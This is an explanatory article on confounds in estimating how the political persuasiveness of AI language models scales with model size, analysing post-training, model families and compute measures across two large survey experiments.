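# Confounds in estimating how AI persuasiveness scales with model size

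## What is a persuasion scaling curve, and how is it estimated?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can change people's opinions through political arguments and conversations. A persuasion scaling curve is a graph of how this ability varies with model size. Each model is a point on the graph, with its size on the horizontal axis and the average change of opinion it causes on the vertical axis. Researchers fit a line through the points and use its slope to estimate how much more persuasive a larger model would be.

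The idea of a persuasion scaling curve comes from research on scaling laws, the regular relations between a model's size and its performance. As models grow, their error in predicting text generally falls along a smooth curve. Performance on particular tasks is less regular, and on some tasks it gets worse with size before it gets better. Persuasiveness could follow any of these patterns, and which one it follows matters to anyone worried that whoever controls the largest models will also have the most effective propaganda. Persuasion is expensive to measure because, unlike a mathematics test that software can mark in seconds, it has to be tested on people, so every point on the curve needs its own group of survey respondents.

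Two large experiments by overlapping teams have produced such curves. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *PNAS*, March 2025) measured the effect of short written messages. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) measured the effect of live conversations.

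### What "size" refers to

A language model is a very long formula containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. The smallest model in the single-message study has 70 million of them, and the largest open model in the conversation study has 405 billion. Training sets the values of the parameters by running the model over text, which the developer has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The number of training tokens is therefore a second quantity that can make a model "bigger". Training compute combines the two. It is the number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that the training takes, and a common approximation is

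training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

In the conversation study, training compute ranges from Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to Grok-3-beta, from Elon Musk's company xAI. Qwen1.5-0.5B has 0.5 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, which gives 7.2 × 10²¹ operations. Grok-3-beta took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations, about 64,000 times as many. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated the Grok-3-beta figure, since xAI has not disclosed the model's parameters or tokens.

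All of this describes pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. If asked for an argument after this phase, a model may continue the text with more requests instead of answering. Post-training is everything the developer does afterwards to make the model answer questions and follow instructions. The formula above does not include post-training, so two models with the same number of parameters and the same training compute can still behave very differently.

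### From a survey to one number per model

The single-message study ran in April and May 2024 with 24 models. Twenty-two were open models, which anyone can download and modify. They came from five model families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon), each a set of models of several sizes from one developer, with similar architecture and training data. Hackenburg and colleagues took the pre-trained versions and gave all 22 the same short post-training on 10,000 examples. The other two were commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers entered both at 300 billion parameters, which they regarded as a cautious lower bound, and checked that larger assumed values gave similar results.

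Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words in favour of each of ten US policy positions, such as abolishing the electoral college, for a total of 720 messages. The participants were 25,982 American adults. Each person was randomly assigned one of the ten issues, then had a 75% chance of getting a message from a model, a 5% chance of getting one by a human writer, and a 20% chance of getting no message and joining the control group. Everyone then answered four questions that together placed their opinion of the policy on a scale from 0 to 100.

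A model's persuasive effect is the average score of people who read its messages minus the average score of a control group. If the readers average 56 on the scale and the control group averages 50, the effect is 6 percentage points. The researchers did not need to know what anyone thought beforehand, because they assigned people to the groups at random. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in party, age, stubbornness and everything else, including unmeasured traits, so the message is the only systematic difference between them.

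Chance does not balance the groups perfectly, however, and the standard error expresses how far off the difference is likely to be. It is roughly the amount by which the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the survey with fresh people:

standard error ≈ √(s²/n₁ + s²/n₀),

where s is the spread of individual opinions (their standard deviation) and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. To take invented but plausible numbers, a spread of 25 points and 400 people in each group give a standard error of about 1.8. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so an effect of 6 points would come with an interval from about 2.5 to 9.5.

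### The two-stage estimate

Estimating a scaling curve takes a further step, because the goal is now to measure how persuasive effects vary with model size. Hackenburg and colleagues used a two-stage procedure from earlier research on campaign messages.

In stage one they estimated the effect of every message separately with an ordinary regression:

opinion = baseline + effect × (1 if the person read this message, 0 if in the control group) + adjustments + error.

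This regression adjusts for political party, ideology and political knowledge, which participants reported before reading anything. Without these adjustments, it would return exactly the difference in means. These characteristics explain part of why opinions differ, so adjusting for them makes the estimated effects more precise. Stage one produces 720 estimated effects, each with a standard error.

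Stage two is a meta-regression, a regression whose data points are themselves estimates:

effect = a + b × ln(parameters) + true variation + sampling error.

Here ln is the natural logarithm and b is the slope. The meta-regression gives more weight to more precise estimates, and precision varied widely in this study. The assignment probabilities imply roughly 350 readers for each model of up to 7 billion parameters, or about a dozen per message, compared with some 2,400 for each of the four largest models, or about 80 per message. All messages on one issue also share a control group. If the control group for foreign aid happened to contain unusually many supporters, for example, every message on foreign aid would look weaker than it was. The meta-regression accounts for the resulting correlations between estimates instead of treating the 720 effects as independent.

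The formula includes "true variation" because models are not expected to lie exactly on a line. Some issues are easier to move people on, some messages are more persuasive than others, and two models of the same size may differ in skill. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the between-model variation (τ, a standard deviation) at 0.98 points. The variation among messages was much larger, at 3.42 points.

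A model of average size in the sample, estimated at 37.9 billion parameters, shifted opinion by 5.77 points. Each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count was associated with an additional 1.26 points (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.87).

### Why a straight line means diminishing returns

Multiplying the number of parameters by about 2.7 raises its natural logarithm by one unit. A doubling is 0.69 units and a tenfold increase is 2.30 units, so the slope of 1.26 amounts to about 0.9 points per doubling and 2.9 points per tenfold increase.

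The relation is a straight line when model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and so does going from 70 to 700 billion, although the first step adds 63 billion parameters and the second adds 630 billion. For a small increase in size, the gain per added parameter is about b divided by the current size. One billion more parameters adds about 0.17 points for a model of 7 billion and less than 0.02 points for a model of 70 billion. On an ordinary axis, the same relation is a curve that rises steeply at first and then becomes almost flat.

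"Diminishing returns" and "steady growth" can describe the same estimate, depending on whether model size is measured on a linear or a logarithmic axis. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), reports a slope of 1.26, and the same slope later appeared in PNAS under a title about diminishing returns. Both titles fit the estimate. Each added parameter increases persuasiveness by less than the one before, but if every generation of models is larger than the last by the same factor, each would gain about the same number of points, provided the line holds. Whether it holds or flattens sooner than a logarithmic curve is a separate question, and answering it depends on how well the data can distinguish one curve from another.

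### The conversation study

The conversation study consists of three experiments conducted with British adults between December 2024 and May 2025, covering 19 models and 707 political positions. Because people could take part in more than one experiment, the sample of 76,977 participations came from 42,357 people.

Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 0–100 scale, explained their view in writing, and then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them. They had to complete at least two turns and could continue for up to ten; conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. The model was told to use one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories or supplying facts and evidence. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

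Measuring people's opinions beforehand is an advantage over the earlier design because what someone thought ten minutes ago strongly predicts what they think now. Adjusting for that initial opinion removes much more noise than adjusting for party or ideology. The persuasive effect is still the difference between the treated and control groups after the conversation, and the adjustment only makes the estimate more precise.

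The levels of the two curves are not comparable. In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues also had some participants read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and the conversation shifted it by 2.94 points more. A model will therefore tend to sit higher on a conversation curve than on a message curve, even if the studies matched in country, issues and year.

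To estimate the scaling curve, the researchers excluded all versions of the models that they had trained specifically to persuade, which left 17 distinct models. Some were open models that they had post-trained themselves with one identical recipe (chat-tuned models), and others were models as their developers had released them (developer post-trained models). The researchers estimated each model's effect in each experiment, as in stage one above, and then regressed the effects on the base-10 logarithm of training compute. The meta-regression had a separate baseline for each of the three experiments, so the slope depends on comparisons among models within the same experiment. Without separate baselines, a model would look more persuasive if it had been tested in an experiment with unusually persuadable participants or unusually easy issues.

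The resulting slope is 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training compute, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13. It pools chat-tuned and developer post-trained models, whose separate slopes differ. It is also not directly comparable to the single-message study's slope of 2.9 points, which is per tenfold increase in parameters, a different amount of growth from a tenfold increase in compute.

### People at random, sizes not

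Both studies randomly assigned participants to models, so the estimated effect of each model is experimental evidence, as in a clinical trial. But developers chose each model's size, along with its training text, architecture, post-training and release date. The slope of persuasiveness against size across models is therefore observational evidence.

Adding participants makes each point on the graph more precise, but it doesn't separate the effect of model size from the effects of other traits that vary with size. For estimating the slope, the sample size is the number of models, which is 24 in one study and 17 in the other. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that model size was "observed (not randomly assigned)" and is therefore subject to the usual concerns about unmeasured confounders.

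The studies also did a good deal to limit this confounding. Giving the open models identical post-training removed one large difference between them, and using model families removed others. In the single-message study, the slope remained when the researchers gave each family its own baseline. But models in the same family can differ in more than size. According to the conversation study's list of models, the Qwen1.5 models with up to 4 billion parameters were trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, those with 7 to 32 billion on 4 trillion, and the one with 72 billion on 3 trillion.

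A confounder is something that affects persuasiveness and also varies with size, so that its effect is mistaken for that of size. If a small model shifts opinion by 5 points and a model ten times larger shifts it by 8, the slope is 3 points per tenfold increase in size. But the developer may have spent far more effort on post-training the large model. If the large model would have shifted opinion by only 6 points with the small model's post-training, then size accounts for 1 of the 3 points and post-training for the other 2, and the slope overstates the effect of size by a factor of three. The slope could also be too low, for example if the developer had trained the large model to be reserved about politics.

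A mediator is something through which model size affects persuasiveness. Suppose large models persuade better than small ones because they stay on topic, while small models often go off topic halfway through a message. Staying on topic is then a mediator. The large models' advantage is a real effect of their size, but it will stop growing once models always stay on topic.

Adding either a confounder or a mediator to a regression shrinks the slope for model size, so the regression results alone cannot show which of the two a variable is. Adjusting for a confounder corrects an error in the estimate, but adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect we want to measure. Telling them apart requires knowing how developers build their models, and much of this is secret for commercial models.

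How much the distinction matters depends on how the slope is used. Hackenburg and colleagues extrapolate the line from the conversation study beyond the largest models of the time and estimate gains of 1.59 points for ten times the compute and 3.19 points for a hundred times, on top of about 10.6 points for the leading models they tested. These figures are a valid forecast of future models only if developers keep changing everything else along with size much as they did before. Reading them as the effect of adding compute alone requires that there is no confounding, which randomising the participants does not guarantee.

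## How much of the curve is post-training rather than size?

Post-training is the most likely confounder of a persuasion scaling curve. Leaving it out of the regression causes omitted-variable bias, and a short formula gives the direction and magnitude of that bias.

Suppose a model's persuasive effect depends on both size and post-training:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(size) + c × post-training + error.

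Here b is the true slope and c is the number of points that each unit of post-training adds. A researcher who cannot observe the post-training has to regress the effect on size alone. On average, this gives

estimated slope = b + c × d,

where d is the extra post-training that models get for each tenfold increase in size, that is, the slope from a regression of post-training on log size.

The bias, c × d, is zero unless post-training affects persuasiveness and also varies with size. If every model gets the same post-training, d is zero and the slope estimate is right on average, even if post-training has a large effect. If post-training differs between models for reasons unrelated to size, it increases the between-model variation τ, which makes the slope estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

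A hypothetical example with four models shows that the bias can go either way. Each model is ten times larger than the last, and size alone would give them persuasive effects of 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, so the true slope is 1 point per tenfold increase in size. Each round of post-training adds half a point.

| Parameters | Effect of size alone | Rounds, if large models get more | Resulting effect | Rounds, if small models get more | Resulting effect |
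|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 10 billion | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 billion | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 1,000 billion | 7 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 7 |

If large models get more rounds of post-training, the number of rounds rises by 2 per tenfold increase in size. The bias is then 0.5 × 2 = 1, and the estimated slope is 2, twice the true slope of 1. If small models get more rounds, so that the number falls by 2 per tenfold increase in size, the bias is −1 and the estimated slope is zero, which makes size appear not to matter.

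A company could easily give its flagship the best post-training, or it could release a very large model with an older post-training recipe and later use its best recipe on a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

### Two slopes from one study

The conversation study includes ten chat-tuned models and seven developer post-trained models. Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a separate line to each group, an analysis they had not pre-registered. The slope was 1.83 points per tenfold increase in training compute (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25) for the chat-tuned models and 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85) for the developer post-trained models.

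To compare the groups directly, they fitted a single regression with a separate slope for each group. The developer slope is lower by 1.39 points (interval −2.72 to −0.11), compared with 1.41 in the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. The difference of 1.39 is slightly smaller than the gap between the separate slopes of 1.83 and 0.32 because the single regression uses the same baselines for the three experiments in both groups.

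The contrast is suggestive, but the interval barely excludes zero, and seven models are too few to estimate the developer slope precisely. These models are also towards the upper end of the compute range, so a curve that flattens there could produce the same contrast without any confounding.

In the joint regression, the advantage of developer post-trained models over chat-tuned ones shrinks as training compute grows. It is about 2.2 points at the compute of Qwen1.5-72B (about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations) and about 0.2 points at that of Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, which is nearly thirty times as much. The developer line is flat largely because the smaller models on it do better than chat-tuned models of their size.

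### Same size, different post-training

Pairs of models with the same size and different post-training give more direct evidence, because comparing them doesn't require estimating a slope. In the third experiment of the conversation study, the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted opinion by 8.62 points and the March 2025 version by 11.76. Hackenburg and colleagues assigned both versions the same training compute, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

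The study's headline difference of 3.50 points pools all conditions of the experiment, including those in which a separate scoring model picked the replies. The difference between the two versions as OpenAI released them is 3.15 points. At the pooled slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, a gain of 3.50 points would take 2.2 tenfold increases (3.50 / 1.59), or about 160 times the compute. A gain of 3.15 points would take about 95 times.

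This comparison depends on the two versions being the same size, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed between them. If it also did more pre-training, some of the gain comes from that.

This uncertainty doesn't affect Qwen1.5-72B, whose size and training tokens are public. The first experiment tested both a version that the researchers chat-tuned, which shifted opinion by 6.26 points, and Alibaba's own chat version, which shifted it by 8.68. The 2.42-point difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is also larger than the gain from a tenfold increase in compute on either of the study's main slopes, 1.59 or 1.83 points.

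The March 2025 version of GPT-4o also beat models that are probably much larger. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the study puts at 5.5 times the compute of GPT-4o, shifted opinion by 10.51 points. Grok-3, at about 12 times the compute, shifted it by 9.05. Based on the pooled slope, they should have beaten GPT-4o by about 1.2 and 1.7 points respectively, but they fell short of the March version by 1.3 and 2.7.

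Differences of this kind can change whether larger models appear more or less persuasive. That experiment included models of three sizes, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. An unweighted line through the three estimates rises by about 0.7 points per tenfold increase in compute if the August version represents GPT-4o, but falls by about 2.4 points if the March version does. Had the researchers tested only one version, the direction of the slope would have depended on when they accessed the model.

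The versions seem to differ partly in how readily they supply facts. When the prompt asked for facts and evidence, the March version made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and its advantage over the August version was largest under that prompt. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower. Across all the developer post-trained models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 75% of the variation in persuasive effects between conditions. A developer can change how readily a model supplies facts without changing its size.

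### One recipe for every model

To address this, each study gave all its open models the same post-training, which makes d zero by design. For the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues took the 10,000 examples from GPT-4 Alpaca, a public collection of instructions paired with answers by GPT-4, and removed refusals and phrases such as "As an AI language model". They made three passes through the examples using low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. For the conversation study, they used 100,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of dialogues. Neither procedure was designed to make the models more persuasive.

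Before choosing the GPT-4 Alpaca dataset, the researchers ran a pilot with 2,325 participants to see how much the post-training method mattered. They post-trained Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on 10,000 examples from each of three public datasets, and also tested Meta's own post-trained version. Each of the four versions wrote 30 messages. The researchers found no significant differences in persuasiveness and concluded that post-training on 10,000 examples was enough to match Meta's version.

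That is a strong conclusion for a pilot of this size. If it divided participants as the main study did, about 440 people read messages from each version. With a spread of 25 points in individual opinions, as in the earlier example, the difference between two versions would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. A true difference as large as the one between the two versions of Qwen1.5-72B would then be statistically significant only about a third of the time. A recipe also affects the slope only if it helps some sizes more than others, and the pilot could not detect this because it tested only one size, 7 billion parameters.

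Hackenburg and colleagues could not apply the remedy to GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the two largest models in the single-message study, because both are closed. If OpenAI and Anthropic had post-trained them in a way that made them less persuasive, the estimated slope would be too low. The researchers consider this unlikely. They argue that persuasion is close to skills developers want, such as argument and creative writing, so suppressing it would damage the model. A developer worried about persuasion would more plausibly train the model to refuse political requests, and neither model refused.

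The evidence from GPT-4o weakens this argument. Both versions held persuasive political conversations, but one was about 3 points more persuasive than the other. Post-training can therefore change persuasiveness a good deal without causing refusals or anyone intending to suppress it. The bias could also go the other way, since the two companies' post-training may have made their models more persuasive than 10,000 Alpaca examples would have.

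### Does the effect of size depend on the recipe?

Identical post-training removes the bias, but the resulting slope is the effect of size under that particular recipe. Developers use far heavier ones. The two slopes are equal only if post-training adds the same number of points at every size. If it doesn't, the equation needs an interaction term:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(size) + c × post-training + e × log₁₀(size) × post-training + error.

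The slope for size is now b + e × post-training. If e is negative, heavy post-training helps small models more than large ones and flattens the curve. If e is positive, it helps large models more and steepens the curve. If all models get the same post-training recipe, e cannot be estimated from the data.

The second experiment of the conversation study varied both model size and post-training. Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters more persuasive. In supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In reward modelling, the Llama model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

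The table gives the persuasive effects in points. The last column shows the gap between the two sizes per tenfold increase in training compute. The larger model used about 50 times as much compute, or 1.7 tenfold increases, so the gap is divided by 1.7.

| Persuasion training | 8 billion | 405 billion | Gap | Gap per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (chat-tuned only) | 5.93 | 7.64 | 1.71 | 1.0 |
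| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.72 | 7.81 | 1.09 | 0.6 |
| Reward modelling | 8.97 | 9.76 | 0.79 | 0.5 |
| Both | 9.07 | 9.93 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

Reward modelling added an average of 2.32 points across both model sizes, while supervised fine-tuning added 0.26, which was not significant. With reward modelling, the 8-billion-parameter model matched or slightly exceeded the persuasiveness of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, using about a fiftieth of the training compute.

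The gap between the sizes is 1.71 points without reward modelling and 0.79 with it, which points to a negative e. The evidence is weak, however, because each of the eight effects has a standard error of around 0.4 points, so the narrowing could be chance. The gap also varies between experiments. In the first one, chat-tuned Llama models of the same two sizes differed by 3.46 points. The reported interaction test is clearly non-significant (p = 0.56), but it tests whether supervised fine-tuning and reward modelling affect each other's gains, not whether those gains depend on size.

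Reward modelling is also an imperfect proxy for developers' post-training. It leaves the Llama model's parameters unchanged and uses a much larger model to help select among its replies during the conversation. An 8-billion-parameter model combined with a GPT-4o-based reward model is a system with more than 8 billion parameters. The gap between the two Llama models may be narrower partly because both used the same large reward model.

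For the developer post-trained models, reward modelling added only 0.63 points on average (interval 0.21 to 1.05). Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models may write more uniform replies, which would leave the scoring model less variety to select from. Their developers may also have already obtained much of the available gain. Either way, the benefit of further post-training depends on the post-training already done, so one cannot simply add a size effect to a post-training effect measured under a light recipe.

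*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) kept model size constant and varied only the training. The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that others had already modified to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasive texts, so they first trained it on web pages promoting conspiracy theories. They then trained it on pairs of claims and arguments, and finally used preference optimisation on pairs of arguments with the more persuasive one marked.

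The researchers randomly assigned 835 American participants to read texts from one of these three versions, texts from GPT-4, or neutral texts. Participants gave their opinion on ten political questions before and after reading, so the outcome is a change in human opinion. The researchers used a language model as a judge only when choosing training settings, to label sample outputs as coherent or gibberish.

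The version trained on arguments changed opinions by 0.30 standard deviations more than the one trained only on conspiracy pages. Preference optimisation added another 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4, though presumably far larger, did no better than the neutral texts.

These results agree with the GPT-4o and Qwen pairs in that training can change persuasiveness while size stays fixed. They are less useful for judging how much ordinary post-training contributes, because the comparison starts from a model trained to continue conspiracy websites, and the arguments may only have restored a skill that this training had damaged. The GPT-4 result is hard to reconcile with the single-message study, where GPT-4-Turbo was among the most persuasive models. It is also hard to reconcile with Dalmiere and colleagues' own supplementary regression, which puts GPT-4 clearly ahead of the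 neutral texts at low, medium and high starting opinions even though the group averages are almost identical. They did not pre-register the study.

The chat-tuned slope of 1.83 is good evidence that size matters when post-training is light and uniform. The few relevant comparisons suggest that size matters somewhat less under the post-training that companies actually use, but the question remains open. The largest chat-tuned model was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a twelfth of the compute of Grok-3. Every model trained with more compute than that was post-trained by its developer, so the cleaner chat-tuned comparison has no data in the range where forecasts for models larger than Grok-3 begin.

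### Differences between model families

Models given identical post-training can still differ in pretraining text and architecture. In the single-message study, every model below 0.5 billion parameters belongs to the Pythia family. If Pythia's pretraining text were poor preparation for political argument, the left end of the curve would be too low and the slope too steep.

A pooled slope can differ from the slope within every family. Suppose family A has models of 1 and 10 billion parameters with effects of 3 and 4 points, and family B has models of 10 and 100 billion with effects of 7 and 8. Within each family, the slope is 1 point per tenfold increase in size. A line fitted to all four models has a slope of 2.5, because family B is also more persuasive for reasons other than size. If A's effects were 7 and 8 and B's were 3 and 4, the pooled slope would be −1.5, although the slope within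 each family would still be 1.

This is the problem that Hackenburg and colleagues checked for when they gave each family its own baseline, known as a family fixed effect:

effect = a(family) + b × ln(parameters) + error.

The slope b then comes only from comparing models within the same family. Anything all members share, such as the developer's general competence or a common training text, cancels out. The single-message slope remained under this check, so it probably doesn't arise only because weaker families have smaller models.

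The check cannot correct for anything that changes with size inside a family, such as the number of training tokens in Qwen1.5. It also depends mainly on small and medium-sized models, a narrower set than the full curve uses. The study includes eight sizes of Pythia and six of Qwen1.5, compared with three each of Llama 2 and Yi and two of Falcon. Pythia and Qwen1.5 therefore supply more than four-fifths of the within-family variation in log size, and all but one of their models have 14 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus add nothing to the check if they are treated as their own family, as in the study's graph, because the researchers entered both at the same size.

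A more general method gives each family its own slope as well as its own baseline, with the slopes varying around a common average. It would show whether extra size increases persuasiveness more in some families than in others. In their main analysis, the researchers let the slope vary this way between political issues. But with only five families, some with only two or three model sizes, the estimate of how much the slope varies between families would be poor.

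The conversation study's published estimates allow a similar rough check. In its first experiment, an unweighted line through the seven chat-tuned Qwen1.5 models rises by about 2.7 points per tenfold increase in training compute, and a line through the three chat-tuned Llama models rises by about 2.1. Fitting one line to all ten models gives a slope of 2.2, while fitting a common slope with a separate baseline for each family gives 2.5. Pooling the families therefore doesn't inflate the slope here and may lower it slightly.

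The Llama models lower the slope because they are mostly the larger ones and do worse than Qwen1.5 models with similar training compute. Qwen1.5-32B and the Llama model with 8 billion parameters each took between 7 and 8 × 10²³ operations to train, but the Qwen model shifted opinion by 7.35 points and the Llama model by 5.24. The Llama model has a quarter as many parameters as the Qwen model and was trained on almost four times as many tokens.

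## Should size mean parameters, training tokens or compute?

Qwen1.5-32B and the Llama model with 8 billion parameters used about the same amount of training compute, but they differ in parameter count and training tokens. The choice of measure therefore matters when comparing the single-message slope, which is based on parameters, with the conversation slope, which is based on compute.

### What each measure leaves out

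The number of parameters determines how much memory a model needs and how much arithmetic it does for each token it writes, but it doesn't reflect how long the developer trained the model. Two models in the conversation study, Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, have almost the same number of parameters. Meta trained the Llama model on 15 trillion tokens and Alibaba trained the Qwen model on 3 trillion, so the Llama model took nearly five times as much compute.

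The parameter count is also ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") and use only a few of them for each token. Such a model might have 1,000 billion parameters in total but use only 100 billion, called active parameters, for any one token. Total parameters are a better guide to how much the model can store, and active parameters to how much computation each token takes. In the single-message study, Hackenburg and colleagues defined size as active parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the methods behind its database of models, likewise counts only the active experts when calculating training compute.

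Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training tokens as the measure of size and found them far less predictive of persuasiveness. This test was weak because models in the same family mostly had the same or similar training text, so token counts differed mainly between the five families, which also differ in many other ways. Token counts vary little in the conversation study too. Among its models with published counts, the largest token count is only 6.5 times the smallest, while the largest parameter count is 810 times the smallest.

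Training compute includes both quantities, but a regression on compute alone assumes that they matter equally. A more general equation would be

effect = a + p × log₁₀(parameters) + q × log₁₀(tokens) + error,

and putting compute on the axis forces p and q to be the same. The conversation study can't test this well. The chat-tuned models with many training tokens are all Meta's and those with few are all Alibaba's, so the effect of tokens can't be separated from other differences between the two companies' models.

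Two models trained with the same number of operations can also differ in quality, because one developer had better text or a more efficient training method. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain found that scores on a science test and a mathematics test rise with compute, but also that recent models such as Microsoft's Phi-4 outperform older ones. A small model trained on the output of a large one, a method called distillation, also benefits from the large model's training, which the small model's compute figure doesn't include.

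The figure also excludes experiments. Epoch AI counts only the final training run, and argues that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute by that count than the older GPT-4.5. GPT-5 would therefore be to the left of GPT-4.5 on a compute axis, although Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5.

Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses while answering. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, which can improve the reply without any change in training compute. Reward modelling in the conversation study also used extra computation on each reply, and it made the Llama models more persuasive without changing their position on the training-compute axis.

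In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues use the misleading term "effective compute" for the total number of operations used in pre-training, with no adjustment. The term usually means compute adjusted for efficiency. The essay *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* defines it as physical compute multiplied by compute efficiency, and assumes that efficiency improves fourfold each year. On that assumption, a model with ten times the physical compute of one released two years earlier has 160 times its effective compute. The study's slope is 1.59 points per tenfold increase in unadjusted compute, so the predicted gain for such a model is 1.59 points, but a reader who applied the slope to adjusted compute would expect 3.5.

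### Converting one slope into the other

The single-message slope of 1.26 points per natural-log unit equals 2.90 points per tenfold increase in parameters (95% interval 1.50 to 4.31).

Converting this to compute requires knowing what happened to training tokens. Compute is proportional to parameters × tokens. If tokens stay fixed, ten times the parameters means ten times the compute, and the slope is still 2.90. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, ten times the parameters means a hundred times the compute. The same 2.90 points are then spread over two tenfold increases, which makes 1.45 each. In general, if tokens grow as parameters to the power k,

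slope per tenfold compute = slope per tenfold parameters / (1 + k).

| Growth in tokens per tenfold increase in parameters | Growth in compute | Single-message slope per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| None (k = 0) | 10-fold | 2.90 |
| 1.8-fold (k = 0.25) | 18-fold | 2.3 |
| 3.2-fold (k = 0.5) | 32-fold | 1.9 |
| 10-fold (k = 1) | 100-fold | 1.45 |

The value of k should come from the same models as the slope. In the single-message study, k was probably well below 1 because training tokens varied little within model families. Among the ten chat-tuned models in the conversation study, k was about 0.25.

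The conversion can be used to test a suggestion by Hackenburg and colleagues, in the conversation study, that conversation "could enjoy greater returns to scale than static messages". The pooled conversation slope of 1.59 is steeper than the single-message slope only if tokens grew more than about 6.7-fold for each tenfold increase in parameters. For the chat-tuned slope of 1.83, the threshold is almost fourfold. Even if tokens also grew tenfold (k = 1), the conversation slopes would be only slightly steeper, and both would fall well inside the converted single-message interval of 0.75 to 2.15.

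The slopes therefore don't support the suggestion, but they don't refute it either, because the studies also differ in country, issues and range of models. The single-message study includes much smaller models, some of which could barely write a coherent message.

A comparison within the conversation study is more favourable. With GPT-4o, conversation added 2.94 points to the 6.1 points of a written message, and with the larger GPT-4.5 it added 3.60 points to 6.9. GPT-4.5 was therefore more persuasive by 0.8 points in written messages and about 1.5 in conversation. But the two models were tested in different experiments with different sets of issues, and the 0.7-point difference in what conversation added could easily be chance.

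The average model size also depends on whether it is calculated from parameter counts or their logarithms. The single-message study reports 5.77 points for a model of average size, which it gives as 37.9 billion parameters. That is the ordinary average of the 24 parameter counts, and the two commercial models dominate it. The regression uses logarithms, whose average corresponds to only about 6.2 billion parameters. If the researchers centred the logarithm in the usual way, by subtracting its mean, the 5.77-point figure applies to a model of about 6.2 billion parameters, though the slope is unaffected.

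### Filling in the secret sizes

Researchers have to guess the parameter counts of closed models. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, far below the 1.7 trillion in unconfirmed reports, but their results were similar for values up to and beyond 1 trillion.

They call their assumption of 300 billion parameters for the two largest models conservative. It is conservative for their claim of diminishing returns, because assuming larger sizes would flatten the curve. But it favors the claim that size increases persuasiveness. If all 24 models lay exactly on the published line with these two at 300 billion, moving both to 1.7 trillion would reduce an unweighted slope from 2.9 to about 2.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

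But the higher figure, 1.7 trillion, is probably not a count of active parameters. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4-Turbo took 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. A model with 300 billion active parameters would use that much compute if it were trained on about 12 trillion tokens. A model with 1.7 trillion would use it on only 2.2 trillion tokens, or about 1.3 per parameter, whereas every open model in the conversation study was trained on more than 35 per parameter. The compute estimate is rough, but 1.7 trillion active parameters would be plausible only if the estimate were far too low.

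The conversation study needed compute figures for four closed models. Its table of models attributes three of them to Epoch AI.

| Model | Operations assumed in the study | Where the figure came from | Figure in Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Epoch AI | Not on the list |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Ten times GPT-4, from insiders' remarks | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
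| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | Epoch AI | 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

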